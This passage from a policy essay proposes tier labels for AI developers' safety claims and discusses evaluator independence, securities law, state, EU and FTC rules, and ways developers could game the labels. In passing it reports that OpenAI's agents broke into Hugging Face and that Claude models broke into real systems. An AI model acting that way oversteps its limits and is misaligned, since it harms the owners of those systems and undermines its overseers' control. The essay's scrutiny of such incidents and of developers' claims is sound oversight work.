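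Publication would also let people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator investigates a company and publishes only a verdict, readers can't tell a careless or overly friendly investigation from a good one. Cotra accepts that outsiders will have to trust METR not to lie, but doesn't want them to have to trust its judgment. Cotra's model is METR's August report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR withheld its prompts and code, but Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as Cotra can.

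The November assessment doesn't meet that standard. Readers can recalculate the trend in benchmark scores, but for much of the rest they have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

Cotra is right that an auditor can't do much with a sentence like "our safeguards are strong". But some claims in system cards, including most measured results, are already precise enough to check, and it would be a waste to wait for a mature science before checking them. Labels could also make more claims checkable. To call something a measured result, the developer has to name the test and the model version, and vague sentences usually don't meet that requirement.

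Cotra works for METR, and some people, including the pseudonymous writer Gyges, doubt that METR is independent enough. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, but in the November assessment it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used them mostly to analyse data.

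METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which is unusually strict compared with accounting, where companies pay their own auditors. But the PCAOB inspects auditors' work and can punish them, whereas nobody inspects METR's work. METR also needs Anthropic's permission to see anything, so it has a reason not to upset the company even without a fee. Under AS 2501, auditors who rely on an outside pricing service should consider whether the company they are auditing can control or significantly influence that service. Anthropic's right to edit METR's summaries raises the same concern.

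Anthropic has since changed the terms, announcing on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the team has six members with company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. Dropping the veto is an improvement, but if Anthropic can still redact the evidence, readers will often be unable to check the team's conclusions.

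Anthropic's evaluators also include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. American rules bar auditors from having significant business relationships of this kind with the companies they audit, so Accenture's opinion of Anthropic's labels should probably count for less than METR's.

### Facts, forecasts and opinions in securities law

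American securities law already distinguishes between kinds of statement, and the distinction matters more to AI developers now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. Investors can sue over a materially false statement of fact in the document a company files to sell shares, even if the company made an honest mistake.

Opinions get more protection. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes. Omnicare had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. The court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. A company can still be liable in three situations:

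1. It did not actually hold the opinion.
2. The opinion contained a false fact. "We believe our televisions are the sharpest because we use a patented technology" is false if there is no such technology.
3. It left out important facts about how it formed the opinion, and these conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" would expect the company to have asked a lawyer.

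Judgment disclosures are meant for something close to the last situation. If a prospectus contained the sentence "we believe our model is below the threshold", investors would probably assume that the company had seriously investigated the question. They might have a legal claim if the company had only asked a few employees and counted a missing answer as a no. But the court also held that a company needn't disclose every fact against its opinion, because investors know that opinions involve weighing evidence.

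Accounting estimates get similar treatment. In *Fait v. Regions Financial* (2011), a federal appeals court held that a bank's estimates of goodwill and loan losses were opinions, though they appeared in its accounts as precise figures.

In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour for forecasts. It protects a listed company from private lawsuits over a forecast if the company identifies the statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Without such warnings, investors still have to prove that the company knew the forecast was false or misleading. Boilerplate does not count as a meaningful warning, so companies have an incentive to name the assumption most likely to fail.

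The safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not rely on it when it wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI research. However, courts sometimes protect well-hedged forecasts under an older doctrine. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and it can now use the safe harbour for later forecasts.

The three tiers don't match these legal categories exactly:

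| Statement | Tier | Likely legal category |
|---|---|---|
| "The model resisted 99% of the attacks in our test" | Measured result | Fact |
| "The model resists 99% of attacks by real users" | Extrapolation | Fact, or an opinion if the company presents it as one |
| "Our next model will resist 99% of attacks" | Extrapolation | Forecast |
| "The model is safe enough to release" | Judgment call | Opinion |

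Developers may be surprised that the safe harbour does not obviously cover the second row, because a claim about how a model behaves today in untested conditions is an extrapolation but not a forecast.

Most system cards are not share offering documents, so these strict rules don't apply to them directly. Investors in a listed company could still sue over a misleading system card, but they would have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

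Legal risk may already affect how companies write. The warning in Anthropic's share filing was closer to METR's view of the research speedup than August's public risk report, which said "not yet by a factor of 2". The filing came later, and Anthropic's newer results may fully explain the difference. But the filing was also the document investors could most easily sue over.

### Other rules and their current status

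California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not distinguish between kinds of statement. It bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow the safety framework they publish under the law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. A developer that redacts a required document must describe and justify the redaction where it can, and keep the full version for five years.

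A developer can limit its legal exposure by promising less. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for supplementing its main safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended this as necessary for flexibility. If the weaker framework is the one that counts under SB 53, Anthropic could break a promise in its main policy without breaking the rule about compliance statements, though it still could not legally mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Calvin also criticised a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal law that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

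The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that has signed the code sends regulators a model report before releasing one of its most capable models. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and state what conditions would invalidate that justification. It must also include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. No other current rule comes as close to the disclosures that accountants require for Level 3, but the public may see only a summary of the report. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it misleading information.

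The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, but it has not announced any findings.

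An older FTC advertising policy would suit tier labels well. If an advertiser writes that "tests prove" a claim, the FTC expects it to have tests that prove it. For a vaguer advertisement, the FTC requires only a reasonable basis. By the same logic, a developer that labels a safety claim "measured result" in its marketing should have the measurement. If it doesn't, the label itself could be deceptive.

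The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, has the nearest deadline. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Financial auditors can test a fair value estimate largely because IFRS 13 and its American equivalent define what is being estimated. Without a similar standard, two AI auditors could check completely different things in the same system card.

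### How developers could game the labels

The simplest trick is to label a judgment as a measurement. A developer can ask ten employees whether a model is safe and report that "90% of expert assessments were favourable". The count is real, but the developer wants readers to believe that the model is safe, and repeating the count would not settle that.

An auditor could check a random sample of the labels. Suppose a system card has 100 claims labelled "measured result" and ten of the labels are wrong. If the auditor checks 20, the chance of finding at least one wrong label is about 90%. If only two labels are wrong, the chance falls to about 36%. Sampling would therefore deter widespread mislabelling, but it would probably miss a developer that disguised one crucial judgment. An auditor should check every claim that supports a threshold decision and sample the rest.

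A developer can also use the judgment label to avoid scrutiny. If it writes "we believe the model would not do this in practice", nobody can prove it wrong by rerunning a test, and securities law gives sincere opinions fairly broad protection. The developer may even have skipped an easy test because it expected a bad result. To prevent this, each important judgment should come with the main contrary results and the reason no test could settle the question. An evaluator with access to internal records could then look for tests that the developer ran but did not report.

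Some judgments have no label. After Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from this explanation. Although the misconfiguration was a fact, attributing Claude's behaviour to it was a judgment, and a label might have made Congress and perhaps Anthropic itself more cautious.

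Gaming is hardest to detect when each choice is defensible but all of them favour the company. JPMorgan's traders did this with prices inside the quoted range. AS 2501 requires auditors to look for bias in each of a company's estimates and across all of them together, and AI evaluators could do the same with labels. If a developer had 12 borderline claims and each independently had an even chance of getting the more flattering label, all 12 would get it only once in 4,096 cases. Real labels aren't assigned at random, but a result like that would justify asking the developer for its reasons.

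Regulators could also encourage mislabelling by accident. If they investigate every claim labelled "judgment call" and leave measured results alone, developers will label more of their judgments as measurements. Some insurers did something similar, reporting Level 2 inputs for values they had inflated themselves. Regulators should therefore penalise developers only for wrong labels, not for admitting that a conclusion is their own opinion.
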